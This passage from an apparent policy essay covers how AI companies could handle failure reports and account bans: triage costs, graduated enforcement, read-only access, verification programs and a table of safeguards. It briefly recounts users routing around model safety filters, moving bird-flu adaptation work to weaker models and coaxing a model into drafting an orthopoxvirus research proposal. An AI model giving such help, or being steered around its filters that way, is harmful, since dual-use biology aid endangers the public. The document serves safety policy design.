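| Full review of every report | 2,500 | 200 | 12.5 |
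| Duplicates grouped first | 1,100 | 200 | 5.5 |
| Two-minute first look | 868 | 180 | 4.8 |

The first look takes the least time, but it misses 20 useful reports every month, and one of them might be about a death. US car safety regulators made this mistake with General Motors' ignition switches. Reviewers could fully review a random 5% of the reports they had set aside. That would take another 98 hours a month and find only about one of the 20, but over a year it would show whether they were missing more useful reports than expected. Any report that mentioned a death, a child or an immediate danger should skip the first look and get a full review.

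If AI-written junk doubled the number of reports to 20,000 and added nothing useful, fully reviewing every report would take 25 hours for each useful one. With the two-minute first look, it would take about 9.5 hours. Sorting therefore reduces the extra work but does not eliminate it, and the channel's budget would have to grow with the number of reports.

### Milder measures than a ban

Companies can sometimes respond to abuse with measures milder than closing an account. Anthropic's usage policy lets the company warn users, or slow or limit their access, before it suspends or terminates accounts. With milder measures, a mistake would do less harm to an honest user, so users would be less afraid to report.

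The mildest measure is to block a single answer. This is enough for most people who ask one forbidden question, including someone in a crisis, who should also be shown where to get help. A person who keeps trying requires a stronger measure.

A company can also limit one capability without restricting the rest of the account. In one Anthropic case, a researcher outside the United States used Claude for several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest. Anthropic estimated that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The limit had therefore prevented much of the possible harm before Anthropic acted against the account.

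The same approach could have helped the security researcher who was examining his own television. If OpenAI had turned off only the functions useful for hacking while it looked into his work, he would have kept his conversations, his credit and ordinary use of ChatGPT.

Limits of this kind depend on filters recognizing dangerous work, and they often can't. A customer of another reseller took about an hour to get Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application proposed weakening a virus by removing one of its genes, so Anthropic's filters let it through, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic concluded that in such fields a filter "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm."

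When a company has to stop all new use, it could still give the user *read-only access*, which would let them see and export past conversations but not start new ones. Users who had just reported a failure would keep their evidence, and those who had lost years of work or a companion they were attached to would at least keep the record.

Read-only access adds little risk in most cases, because the user has already seen the answers. Before Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was developing guided missiles, the group had built simulation software that ran without Claude. It could have kept using the software even after losing access to its old conversations. Some old conversations are still dangerous, for example if they contain instructions that the user hasn't saved. The company could withhold those conversations, give sealed copies to the outside panel, and release the rest.

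A company could give banned users read-only access without waiting for a new law or institution, and this would help users even if they never reported anything. Anthropic already comes close by letting many banned users export their data.

None of these measures is enough for the most serious cases. If someone is breaking into a hospital's computers, the company should cut off every account it can link to them.

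### Verification programs

Some people need to do things that look dangerous. A security specialist may have to test a system by writing code that attacks it, and a virologist may have to ask how a virus spreads. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let these users apply for adjusted safeguards. After studying its biology cases, Anthropic wrote that "trusted user programs" were the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

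Verification helps because the company learns who the users are and what they plan to do before its software flags them. It should reduce mistaken bans among professionals, but it doesn't rule them out. In the summer of 2026, two people who lost their ChatGPT accounts said they already had OpenAI's approval for cybersecurity work.

Verification also does not show what a person intends. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and the company did not claim they meant harm. An identity check would have confirmed that they were scientists, but not whether their experiments were safe. Even knowing a scientist's intentions may not show whether the work is safe. Anthropic pointed out that thousands of researchers worked for the Soviet Union's biological weapons program, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

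These programs leave out many people who might find a failure. Someone who tests software as a hobby may have no employer to confirm their work. People in countries where a company doesn't offer its services can't legitimately use the product, let alone apply. Personal connections may matter too. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programs. Applicants without such contacts sometimes heard nothing back.

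The programs also don't help someone who finds a failure by accident. Verification should therefore be a way to get permission for risky work, and protection for reporting a failure should never depend on it.

### Matching safeguards to protections

Each protection in the table can be abused, and most of the safeguards inconvenience honest users, for example through a delay or a limit on what they can submit.

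| Protection | Abuse it invites | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The company can't use a report as grounds for a penalty | Someone reports a conversation to stop the company from acting on it | The company can still act on evidence it found independently |
| Waiver for an unplanned breach | Someone plans a breach and reports it to escape a ban | The waiver covers one promptly reported conversation, excludes serious misuse, and leads to a review after two uses in a year |
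| Anonymous reporting | A person or group sends many false reports | Staff check digital signatures and count the failures they can reproduce |
| Submission of whole conversations | Dangerous material reaches staff or thieves | Users encrypt the file, few people hold the key, and the channel refuses child abuse images |
| A reply to every reporter | Poor reports overwhelm the staff | The channel pays no rewards, groups duplicates and checks a sample of what it sets aside |
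| An explanation for every ban | Attackers learn how the company detected them | The user gets a general reason at first, while the panel sees the full evidence |
| Outside appeal | An attacker wins by showing the panel one innocent conversation | The panel sees evidence from linked accounts, and the suspension continues until it decides |
| Read-only access after a ban | A banned user retrieves dangerous instructions | The company withholds those conversations and gives the panel a sealed copy |
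| Verification for risky work | An approved user misuses the extra access | Approval covers only the stated work, expires, and does not end monitoring |
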